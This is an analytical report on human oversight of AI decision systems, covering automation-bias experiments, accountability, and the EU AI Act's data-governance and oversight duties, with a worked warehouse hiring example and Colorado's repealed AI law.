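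Reviewers caught 82% of the errors involving mixed-up digits and about 77% of those involving figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for reporting emissions. An organisation that reports a single catch rate could therefore be hiding a serious weakness. The recruiter in the warehouse example might easily notice a misspelled name but miss a score that penalises carers.

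People who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts. They missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. This result probably depends on the test, because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so suspicion helped. If only 2% of a system's output were wrong, the same suspicion could easily do more harm than good, so an employer should be careful about choosing sceptics to review an accurate system.

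The researchers also offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, with no clear effect. A bonus that small may not show much about incentives. In another variation, reviewers who rejected a figure had to supply the right one. They then rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed.

When a task calls for subjective judgment, people may move towards the model's view. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people labelled texts, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made them feel more confident and brought their labels closer to the model's. The model then scored much higher when graded against those labels than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. An employer that measures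 its software's accuracy by how often recruiters agree with it may overestimate that accuracy for the same reason.

Much of the other recent work concerns doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In 2025, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients' care but took longer. In 2026, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs. Doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either of the later trials.

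*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to compare its results with the worked example. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the response of CORA, a system that uses a language model and cites medical sources, and could change their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

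That is a clear success for CORA as an adviser, but if the physicians are treated as its overseers, they introduced more errors than they corrected. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases and wrong in 92. The physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of the cases that CORA got wrong (about 34%) and a wrong answer in 67 of the cases that it got right (about 10%). Their final answers contained 128 errors, compared with 92 if a hospital had accepted every answer from CORA. However, the test supplied a list of possible answers, which doctors do not have with real patients, and it provides little evidence about what happens when a system misses something that a doctor can see in the room.

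CORA's citations both helped and misled the physicians. When physicians started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from CORA, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a citation was supportive. Those who already found the wrong answer tempting may have been more likely to think the citations supported it.

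### What made people better reviewers

Expertise seems to help people avoid automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four without it had tested experts on tasks like those they do at work. Several of the nine had used online workers on unfamiliar problems, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime.

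But experts also sometimes follow wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold, which corrected 29 judgments but made 38 correct ones wrong. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. The study reports a 7% rate of automation bias, calculated by dividing those 38 judgments by all 560 assessments. The AI probably gave no wrong advice in many of the 560, so the risk of an expert being misled when the AI is wrong would be higher than 7%.

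People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half after adjustment. Because every physician had access to ChatGPT, the trial shows how much bad advice can hurt trained people's performance, but not whether they would have done better without any advice.

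A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested 72 AI-trained physicians on six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating produced by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be slight or large.

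The warning may have helped because it pointed to particular cases. The AI Act's instruction to keep overseers aware of automation bias could mean little more than a general caution. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had a clear general caution, and it did not stop the discrimination. But if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a case-by-case warning system will show the physician a green light beside a wrong answer, which could have much the same effect as a misleading citation.

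It is harder to tell whether taking more time helps. In Beck's experiment, the time people spent was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, but people who took longer were more accurate once the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences. People who took longer also overturned more correct figures. Wilson and colleagues gave participants a test of unconscious racial associations before the hiring task. Choices that went against racial stereotypes rose by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is at most a promising lead.

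Most of these experiments tested people working alone. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. Professionals who get a confident answer from software may stop asking colleagues for advice, and so lose their criticism. This is plausible, and an employer could test it by having two recruiters discuss a sample of cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people have to account for their decisions. The effect of a human check on accuracy has to be measured for a particular reviewer and system, as Green proposed, because this evidence does not support a general belief that such checks make systems more accurate.

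### Someone must answer for the decision

Someone harmed by a decision should be able to get an explanation and, if the decision was wrong, a remedy. A machine cannot owe either, because it has no legal personality, owns nothing and does not fear penalties. A person must therefore take responsibility. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a doctor who reviews and confirms an AI diagnosis and can then answer for it if the patient is harmed.

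The last step does not follow, because companies and public bodies can also answer for decisions. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber, not an individual reviewer, for suspensions that it found were made without human involvement. Accountability requires an identifiable person or organisation to be responsible, but it does not require anyone to review each output.

Human review can even make accountability worse. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it. She called this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

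One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died, and much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. But automation also contributed, because it normally flew the aircraft and so left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, then required them to take over when the task was hardest.

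The warehouse recruiter could be in a similar position. Suppose the employer sets a target of 300 applications a day and provides unexplained scores. A rejected applicant later proves discrimination, and the employer replies that a trained recruiter approved every refusal. The recruiter's name is on the decision, but the software company chose the training data and the employer chose the target. Green warned that oversight policies allow vendors and agencies to avoid accountability in this way.

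The recruiter may also struggle to prove that the software misled them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision or that an oversight arrangement encourages it. An employer can afford an expert more easily than a recruiter can.

Defenders of oversight can reply that responsibility should follow control. It is fair to blame a recruiter who had the file, enough time and the authority to disagree, but still approved an obviously bad rejection. If the recruiter lacked any of these, responsibility should lie with whoever designed the job. This defence works, but it requires organisations to give reviewers all three. Liability rules decide who pays, but an employer can prevent much of the problem by checking beforehand that the person can do the assigned task.

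Corrêa and colleagues think the AI Act's rules on human oversight are incomplete. The Act requires the provider to identify the oversight measures, although the deployer knows more about the workplace, but does not require the two to work together before the system is first used. They call the individual overseer "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". In their view, the deployer's freedom to organise oversight comes with an obligation to specify and test the overseer's tasks.

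Having a named individual decide still has some value. An employer can compensate an applicant for a refusal that nobody considered, but it cannot honestly tell her what anyone thought of her application. A recruiter who expects to explain the decision to her may also read her file more carefully. That benefit is uncertain, and it disappears if the recruiter has only seconds to decide.

### Judgment by another person

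Some people would object to a machine's decision even if it were accurate and a company took responsibility for it. They argue that certain decisions involve judging a person, for example whether someone deserves leniency or can be trusted with a child. Judging someone properly requires considering circumstances that no rule covers and understanding what they mean to that person, which, in their view, only another human being can do. They conclude that the person is owed a human decision, whether or not it is more accurate.

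Corrêa and colleagues illustrate the role of empathy with a student who keeps failing assignments. A teacher who talks to the student learns about problems at home, such as having to care for siblings, and extends the deadlines. A system that applied the same standard to everyone would only record the failures.

In the example, the teacher both discovers a relevant fact and responds to it with understanding. A language model can now ask a student why the work is late and take the answer into account. If empathy matters because it brings facts to light, the claim that only humans can provide it is weaker than it used to be. But better software makes no difference if empathy matters because people are entitled to have someone understand their situation. This second version of the argument is more distinctive, but harder to prove to anyone who does not already share the intuition.

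Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, set limits on decisions made by algorithm in two 2019 rulings. The cases arose from a school reform under which the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts. Some teachers ended up in provinces far from those they had requested, while lower-ranked colleagues got better places.

In judgment no. 2270, in April, the court accepted that public authorities could use algorithms for large, standardised procedures. It even saw an advantage in ruling out negligence or bad faith by officials. But it treated the algorithm as a kind of administrative rule, which citizens and judges must be able to understand. The teachers won because nobody could explain how the system had reached its results.

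In Judgment no. 8472, in December, the court added that an algorithm may not be the only basis of an official decision. Drawing on Article 22 of the GDPR, it required a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or refuting the automated result. It also required authorities to make the system's logic understandable and to prevent discrimination.

These rulings give only limited support to the idea that people are owed human judgment. An official could check an assignment against the rankings, and reject it if necessary, without considering what a move across the country would mean for the teacher. The requirement fits the arguments from error and accountability at least as well.

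Juli Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law at the University of Barcelona, has proposed a firmer limit, the "reserve of humanity" (*reserva de humanidad*). The law would reserve certain public decisions for human officials, although software could still assist them. These would mainly be discretionary decisions, in which an official has to weigh competing interests, because Ponce Solé argues that good administration then calls for care and empathy that a machine does not have. A machine could still decide cases where the law fixes the result once the facts are known, such as calculating a pension from years of contributions.

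Similarly, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative act only if legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of assessment.

Discretion also lets officials treat similar people differently. Two officials can read the same file and disagree, and either may be harsher at the end of a long day. A machine that applies one standard to everyone may be fairer, and an outsider can test it on thousands of invented cases. Personal preferences can also affect human decisions. When the Joint Research Centre's professionals were asked what they looked for in an applicant, Germans and Italians each tended to prefer people of their own nationality. Empathy may be similarly uneven if officials find it easier to understand people whose lives resemble their own.

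One reply is that applying a standard consistently is fair only if the standard itself is fair. Software that marks down every career gap treats a woman who cared for a parent the same as someone who stopped looking for work. The employer could add an exception for carers, but the next applicant's gap may have a cause that nobody thought to list. Human judgment is most valuable in such cases, and an organisation could have people decide them while software applies the ordinary rule.

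It remains unclear how much accuracy to give up for human review. In the worked example, human review produces 370 additional errors, and the people affected by them also had a claim to a proper decision. Ponce Solé's focus on discretion eases this conflict, because when officials have a real choice between several lawful outcomes, there may be no single correct answer against which to count errors. A pension calculation does have a correct answer, and a claimant who insists on a decision by an official may be less likely to get it.

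## Duties on data and bias before the system is used

Some of a hiring tool's errors cannot be seen in any single application. Suppose a tool selects 30% of the applicants from one group and 20% from another, although the groups are equally suitable. Because the tool rejects most applicants in both groups, no single rejection looks unusual, and a reviewer can notice the problem only by comparing the two selection rates.

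### How many people it takes to see a gap

Selection rates also differ by chance, so anyone testing for a real gap has to decide in advance how often they can accept being wrong. The usual choices are a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%. A 5% significance level means the test will report a gap 5% of the time when the tool's underlying selection rate is the same for both groups. With 80% power, the test will miss a real gap of the expected size 20% of the time.

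For rates of 30% and 20%, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket reflects how much the two rates vary by chance, and the last one is the gap between them. Because the formula squares the gap, small gaps are much harder to detect. Telling 30% from 25% takes about 1,250 people in each group.

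If an employer had sixty applicants, thirty from each group, the tool would on average select nine from one group and six from the other. Few people would find that suspicious, and a statistical test would detect the gap only about one time in seven.

A large employer could find the gap by monitoring the tool in use, but only after it had screened several hundred people. By the time 290 people had applied from each group, the tool would have selected about 87 from one and 58 from the other. At the first group's rate, it would have selected about 29 more people from the second. The software company can run the same test on old applications before any employer uses the tool.

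Other errors may never be discovered once a tool is in use. An employer sees how well the people it hires perform, but not how well the people it rejects would have performed, so its records won't show whether the tool wrongly rejected carers. Before selling the tool, the company could use it to score supervisors whom employers had hired without it, and check whether good supervisors with career gaps got low scores. This test is imperfect because human recruiters chose those supervisors and may also have been prejudiced against carers.

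A gap in selection rates is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove unfairness. Suppose a job requires a forklift licence, which 30% of one group and 20% of the other hold, and the tool selects exactly the licence holders. The tool fails demographic parity, a fairness measure that requires equal selection rates, but passes equalised opportunity, which requires it to select the same share of *qualified* people from each group. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, criticise the Act for not specifying any such measure. A single compulsory measure would give companies more certainty, but if it were demographic parity, it would count against the licence requirement even if the job could not be done safely without a licence.

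### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to look for these errors. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. The article covers the data a provider uses to train a system, to tune it (validation) and to check it independently before release (testing). If a provider builds a system without training a model, the duties cover only the testing data.

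Article 10 requires the provider to consider its design choices, and the most important one for the warehouse tool is what to predict. No database records who is a good supervisor, so the provider needs something it can count, perhaps years of unbroken service. That choice penalises the woman who took two years off to care for a parent, however accurate the records are. Article 10 also requires attention to assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", so the provider should ask whether unbroken service has much to do with being a good supervisor.

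The duties also cover where the data came from, how the provider collected it and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Payroll records, for instance, may show that someone stopped work but not why. If the company bought its records from a supplier, there is also the question of who is responsible for them. Preparing the data can introduce new errors. If an engineer deletes "incomplete" work histories, the remaining records may include almost no carers.

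The provider must then examine the data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. For example, penalising career gaps may indirectly discriminate against women if more women than men take time off to care for relatives, even though a career gap is not itself a protected characteristic.

How easily an examiner can detect bias depends on which groups they compare. Suppose the tool selects 30% of people without a career gap and 5% of people with one, and that 20% of women and 4% of men have gaps. It then selects 25% of women and 29% of men. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 1,900 women and 1,900 men, whereas detecting the difference between people with and without career gaps takes only a few dozen of each. No formula can identify career gaps as the comparison to make, but an examiner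 who knows why people leave work is more likely to think of it.

If the examination reveals a bias, the provider must take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" it. The company might add records of supervisors with career gaps, or have the system predict something other than unbroken service. The provider must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and determine how to address them. If the company has records of only twelve supervisors who took time off, it could collect more or advise employers not to rely on the system's scores for applicants who have done so.

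Finally, the data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place and setting where employers will use the system. A tool trained on applicants in large cities might wrongly treat winters without work as career gaps in CVs from a region where seasonal work is common.

The Act does not specify how representative data must be, and even a perfectly representative sample can be too small for a bias test. If a minority makes up 5% of applicants, a representative sample of 1,000 contains 50 of them. Detecting a gap between rates of 30% and 20% would take about 134 minority applicants, even with all the other applicants for comparison, so the sample would need nearly 2,700 people. Collecting extra records from the minority may be cheaper, but it makes that data set less representative. Article 10 allows for this because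 a provider can meet the criteria with a combination of data sets.

Most of these duties concern the provider's process. A provider that examines its data properly and takes appropriate measures may comply even if some bias remains. Allowing some bias is probably unavoidable because different measures of fairness can conflict, but it means that compliance depends heavily on what counts as "appropriate". For example, a regulator will have to decide whether a company that found a four-point gap and did not correct it had a good enough reason.

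### Feedback loops and the employer's own data

A tool that is fair when an employer buys it can become unfair by learning from its own results. Suppose carers make up 10% of applicants, and the tool selects 20% of them and 30% of everyone else. Carers would make up only about 7% of the people selected. If the tool then learns from those people, it has fewer examples of successful carers than before and may score later carers even lower.

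Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also deal with any of these feedback loops that remain. The warehouse company could keep a fixed set of older applications for testing each update, or stop the tool from treating its own refusals as evidence that someone was unsuitable.

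Many providers instead release a fixed system and retrain it every year or so. It is less clear that such a system "continues to learn" in the sense of Article 15(4). But Article 10 also requires providers to look for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs, so a provider could hardly ignore this feedback loop when preparing data for the next version.

The employer, as deployer, has a narrower duty. Under Article 26(4), it must ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls that data. Input data is what the system uses to produce a particular output, such as an applicant's CV. The employer does not write the CVs, but it designs the application form. If the form asks for a continuous list of jobs and has no space to explain a break, it makes the input worse, and even a well-trained tool may produce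 a bad score.

The word "representative" makes more sense for all the applications together than for one person's CV. An employer that uses the tool only on applications from one website, for instance, may be using it on a very different group of people from the one the provider tested it on. To notice this, the employer needs to know which group the provider used. The provider's instructions must describe the system's performance for specific groups and give specifications for input data, but only "when appropriate".

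### Using sensitive data to measure bias

Comparing how a tool treats ethnic groups requires knowing each applicant's ethnicity. The GDPR generally prohibits organisations from using data about ethnicity, health, religion and certain other sensitive matters, which it calls special categories of personal data. A provider could therefore have a duty to look for ethnic bias but no lawful way to measure it. Sex and age are not special categories, so comparing women with men does not raise this problem.

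Leaving ethnicity out of the data does not make a tool fair, because names, postcodes and schools can reveal something about it. Without data on ethnicity, the provider will find it harder to detect any resulting bias.

Article 4a, which the EU added to the AI Act in July 2026, resolves the conflict by allowing a limited exception. Providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" use special-category data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct the biases that Article 10 covers. They must still comply with the GDPR, and must also meet six conditions:

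1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical measures limit re-use of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy protection, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
3. The provider strictly controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
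4. No other party receives the data or has access to it.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's records explain why it was strictly necessary to use this data and why other data would not have been enough.

Synthetic data will sometimes be enough to detect bias. To test whether foreign-sounding names affect a tool's scores, a provider can write pairs of CVs that are identical except for the names and compare the results. This does not require data on any real person's ethnicity. But it will not show whether the tool marks applicants down for a pattern of work that is more common among real applicants from one ethnic group. To find that out, the provider probably needs to know the ethnicity of real people.

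The ban on sharing may cause practical problems. An employer may have collected applicants' ethnicity on equal-opportunities forms, while the software company has the expertise to test the tool. The employer cannot simply send the forms to the company, so it may have to run the test itself with the company's help. It is also unclear from the wording whether an outside auditor working for the provider counts as another party.

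Deletion protects applicants, but a provider may then have to collect sensitive data again to test the next version. Article 4a also does not require applicants to disclose their ethnicity. If those who disclose it differ from those who decline, the provider may measure the gap between ethnic groups wrongly, even with a large sample.

Article 4a already applies, but the Article 10 duties for hiring tools do not begin until December 2027. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the early start lets providers look for bias while they prepare to comply. The original AI Act had a similar exception in Article 10(5), but it covered only providers of high-risk systems and would have started with their other duties.

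The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The preamble gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences, where bias could prevent some groups from using a public service. The same six conditions apply, but the paragraph expressly "does not create any obligation" to test for bias.

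The warehouse employer may therefore check whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic group, but Article 4a does not require it to. It might prefer not to know, since a test that finds a gap creates evidence for rejected applicants to use. But indirect discrimination can be unlawful even when it is unintended, so an employer that does not test could still lose a case. That risk may persuade a cautious employer to test, though others may decide against it because they think applicants are unlikely to find out.

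### What the data protection authorities wanted

In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor commented on an earlier draft of Article 4a in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. They supported a wider exception in principle, because undetected bias can harm more people than the testing itself. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems could include every system capable of serious harm.

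The authorities were worried about abuse. The Commission's draft had lowered the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems, and to "necessary and proportionate" for the rest. A company might then have collected health data for a bias test because it was convenient, even if other data would have worked. The authorities asked for "strictly necessary" to apply to all systems. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to allow the exception only where the possible harm from bias was serious enough to justify using sensitive data.

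They also found the word "may" unclear, since it could mean either that companies were free to test for bias or that the duty to test now covered every AI system. They asked lawmakers to decide which meaning applied and to give examples of the systems they had in mind.

The final text meets most of these requests. It restores the requirement of strict necessity in both paragraphs, limits the wider permission to the kinds of bias listed in Article 10, and rules out a duty to test. The permit example is rather brief, though, and the article sets no separate threshold for how serious the harm must be. A bias "likely" to have "a negative impact on fundamental rights" could be fairly minor, so strict necessity will have to prevent most of the abuse the authorities feared.

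### The duty that Colorado repealed

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) took a different approach, imposing a general duty on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. They had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability.

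Developers had to tell deployers how they had examined their data sources for suitability and bias. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year and after major changes, and check every year that it was not causing discrimination. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to inform the Attorney General and known deployers. Unlike Article 4a, the act required many organisations that only used a system to look for bias in it.

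None of these duties took effect. The legislature postponed them from February to June 2026, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which provides for notices, explanations and human review on request. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that the Act passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1.

Supporters of the repeal thought the old law was too demanding. Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and later argued that replacing it would help innovation and entrepreneurship. Even Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" in an interview with CBS News (2026).

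The complaint about complexity is partly justified. An employer with sixty applicants a year would have had to check annually for discrimination without enough applicants to detect even a large gap. But this supports relieving employers more than it supports relieving developers, who can test a tool on thousands of old applications and share the results with every customer.

xAI also brought a constitutional challenge in April 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). It argued that designing an AI model is protected speech and that Colorado was forcing it to adopt the state's views on fairness. The US Justice Department asked to join the case. When the legislature acted, enforcement was already on hold and the court had not ruled on xAI's arguments. The free speech argument seems more plausible for a chatbot that writes about politics than for a tool that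 scores warehouse applicants.

xAI also called the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague, as CFO Dive reports. Since the act covered only *unlawful* treatment or impact, it borrowed its standard from existing discrimination law, which employers already have to follow. The vaguer part was "reasonable care", because a developer could not know how much testing would satisfy a court. The act tried to help by presuming that companies had taken reasonable care if they carried out its specific duties.

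*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, objects that the new law removes important safety and testing requirements, exempts many organisations and does not let individuals sue. Representative Javier Mabrey made a similar complaint about lawsuits and said the bill did "nowhere near enough", but voted for it because he considered some regulation better than none. A coalition of labour and consumer groups welcomed it as a "good first step".

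Discrimination remains unlawful in Colorado, so the repeal mainly removes the duty to look for it in advance. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will probably keep using AI governance frameworks to show reasonable care. Large companies with good lawyers may well do so. Others have less reason to, because the new act drops the legal presumption in favour of companies that did this work.

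A change in developers' disclosure duties may matter just as much. The old law required developers to disclose "known or reasonably foreseeable" limitations. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires them to disclose known limitations and, to the extent known, the categories of training data. A developer that never tests its tool for bias will know of fewer limitations and so have less to disclose.

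The new rights to an explanation and a human review help an applicant whose file contains a mistake. They do little about the gap between 30% and 20%, because neither the applicant nor the reviewer sees the other 579 files. The critics are right that Colorado kept the protections that apply to individual cases and dropped the ones that could have revealed a pattern across them.

### Is data governance human oversight?

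Under Article 14(2) of the AI Act, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". Article 10 is one of those other requirements. This suggests that the provider first deals with bias in the data, and a human overseer then deals with whatever remains.

On a narrow reading, oversight covers only a system in use, so data governance falls outside it. Article 14(1) concerns oversight during use, and the article then lists what an overseer must be able to do: understand the system, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. All of this assumes a running system, whereas an engineer who checks payroll records a year before the tool's release has no output to override.

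The narrow reading also has a practical advantage, since keeping the duties separate rules out two excuses. If checking data counted as oversight, a provider might argue that careful work on the data made a capable overseer unnecessary, or that a capable overseer made up for careless work on the data. The second excuse would be especially dangerous, because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did poorly at preventing discrimination by a biased system.

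The words "in particular" support a broader reading because they do not mean "only". Oversight can also address risks that the other requirements were meant to remove. Article 14(3) includes measures that the provider builds into a system before release, so at least some oversight happens before anyone uses it. An overseer must also understand the system's limitations. If nobody has compared its results for people with and without career gaps, the overseer cannot learn from the instructions whether the results differ, however good their training.

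Data governance also depends on human judgment. Someone has to decide whether unbroken service is a fair measure of a supervisor, and which groups to compare. These decisions affect every later applicant, whereas a recruiter's decision to override a score affects one. If oversight is meant to let people prevent harm, it would be strange to count only the recruiter's decision as oversight.

The narrow reading fits Article 14 better, mainly because of the words "during the period in which they are in use". But human oversight as a legal principle is broader than that article. It covers arrangements that let people understand and correct a system, including checks on its data. For some errors, these are the only checks that can work before people are harmed.

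The choice of reading affects which duty a company has broken. Suppose the warehouse company never examined its records for bias, but gave employers clear scores, good training materials and a working stop button. On the narrow reading, it has breached Article 10 but may have complied with Article 14. On the broader reading, it may have breached both, because it left the overseer unable to understand an important limitation of the tool. On either reading, the diligence of the employer's recruiter would not excuse the company's failure to check its data.

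## Control of a system while it runs

Even a provider that checks its data carefully will sell a system with some faults, and a few will appear only once employers start using it. Under Article 14(1) of the AI Act, the provider must make effective oversight possible while the system is in use, and this duty extends to the system's screens and controls.

Paragraph 3 gives the provider two ways to do this, which it can combine. It can build a measure into the system, such as a button that holds all unsent refusals, or identify a measure for the employer to carry out, such as comparing selection rates every week. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the provider must identify them before it puts the system on the market. A company that sells the warehouse tool and leaves employers to work out how to supervise it therefore breaks the rule.

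### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple system may not need all five in full.

The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. For the warehouse tool, the provider would need to supply its test results, including any that show the tool works badly for some groups of applicants, and a screen showing how the tool treats applicants overall. If the overseer can only open one application at a time, the provider has not met this requirement, even if each page is clear.

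Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the list covers the system's output but not its input. The input can matter just as much. If the application form drops any job that ended more than ten years ago, an overseer who does not know this may mistake an experienced supervisor for a beginner.

The provider must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias. It could show how often the tool has been wrong, and it should avoid making agreement easier than disagreement. A provider would struggle to defend a screen where accepting a score takes one click but rejecting it opens a form with ten compulsory fields. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the list names only this bias and leaves out tiredness, poor motivation and many other factors. The omission may not matter much, because paragraph 1 requires effective oversight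 in general, so a provider cannot ignore tiredness just because paragraph 4 does not mention it.

The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 could mean a 62% chance that the applicant would be a good supervisor, a rank above 62% of other applicants, or 62 points on the company's own scale. If a trained recruiter could reasonably mistake a rank for a probability, the provider has not met this requirement.

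Explanations help with this, but they can also make a wrong output more convincing. The EDPS paper on human oversight describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The recruiter can use a note such as "low score: short employment history" to interpret the score, but not to judge whether to believe it.

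The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. These options need different controls. To process one applicant without the tool, the recruiter needs a way to handle the application without a score. Overriding a score means replacing it before it takes effect, while reversing it may mean reopening a refused application and writing to the applicant again. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person change something. For example, a screen might let the recruiter change a refusal to an interview, but an overnight update then changes it back.

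Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene or stop the system, with a button or similar control, so that it halts "in a safe state". A factory robot may have to lower its load first. For the warehouse tool, a safe state might mean that it sends nothing and keeps every application. The tool has not stopped safely if applicants still receive an automatic refusal when the vacancy closes.

Checking that someone "properly" understands a system is much harder than checking that it has a stop button. Sterz and colleagues call the list a "loose collection of items" for this reason, and they expect courts will have to work out what "effective" means.

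### What the employer must do

The overseers that an employer appoints under Article 26(2) need competence, training and authority, as well as support. It is not enough to appoint a senior manager who can stop the tool but doesn't know what the score means, or an analyst who understands the score but needs a director's permission to act on it.

The power to override a system can be of little use in practice, as Poland's job centres show. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. The EDPS also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An employer that organised oversight this way would probably breach Article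 26(2) on training, authority and support.

Article 26(5) requires the employer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the market surveillance authority, and either the provider or the distributor, without undue delay. The Act borrows its concept of risk from product safety law, where a risk is a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. One doubtful refusal would not normally meet that test, but several weeks in which almost nobody with a career gap got through might well do so. The employer's duty to act does not depend on having proof.

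Under the Act, banks and other financial institutions count as having met the monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider the deployer's duties minimal. They read Article 26(5) as requiring the deployer only to observe the system passively and to suspend its use when a risk arises, and they conclude that the deployer need not carry out the oversight measures the provider has identified.

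That conclusion seems too pessimistic. Article 26(1) requires deployers to use the system in accordance with its instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's measures. An employer can therefore choose which member of staff compares the selection rates every week, but it can hardly omit the comparison.

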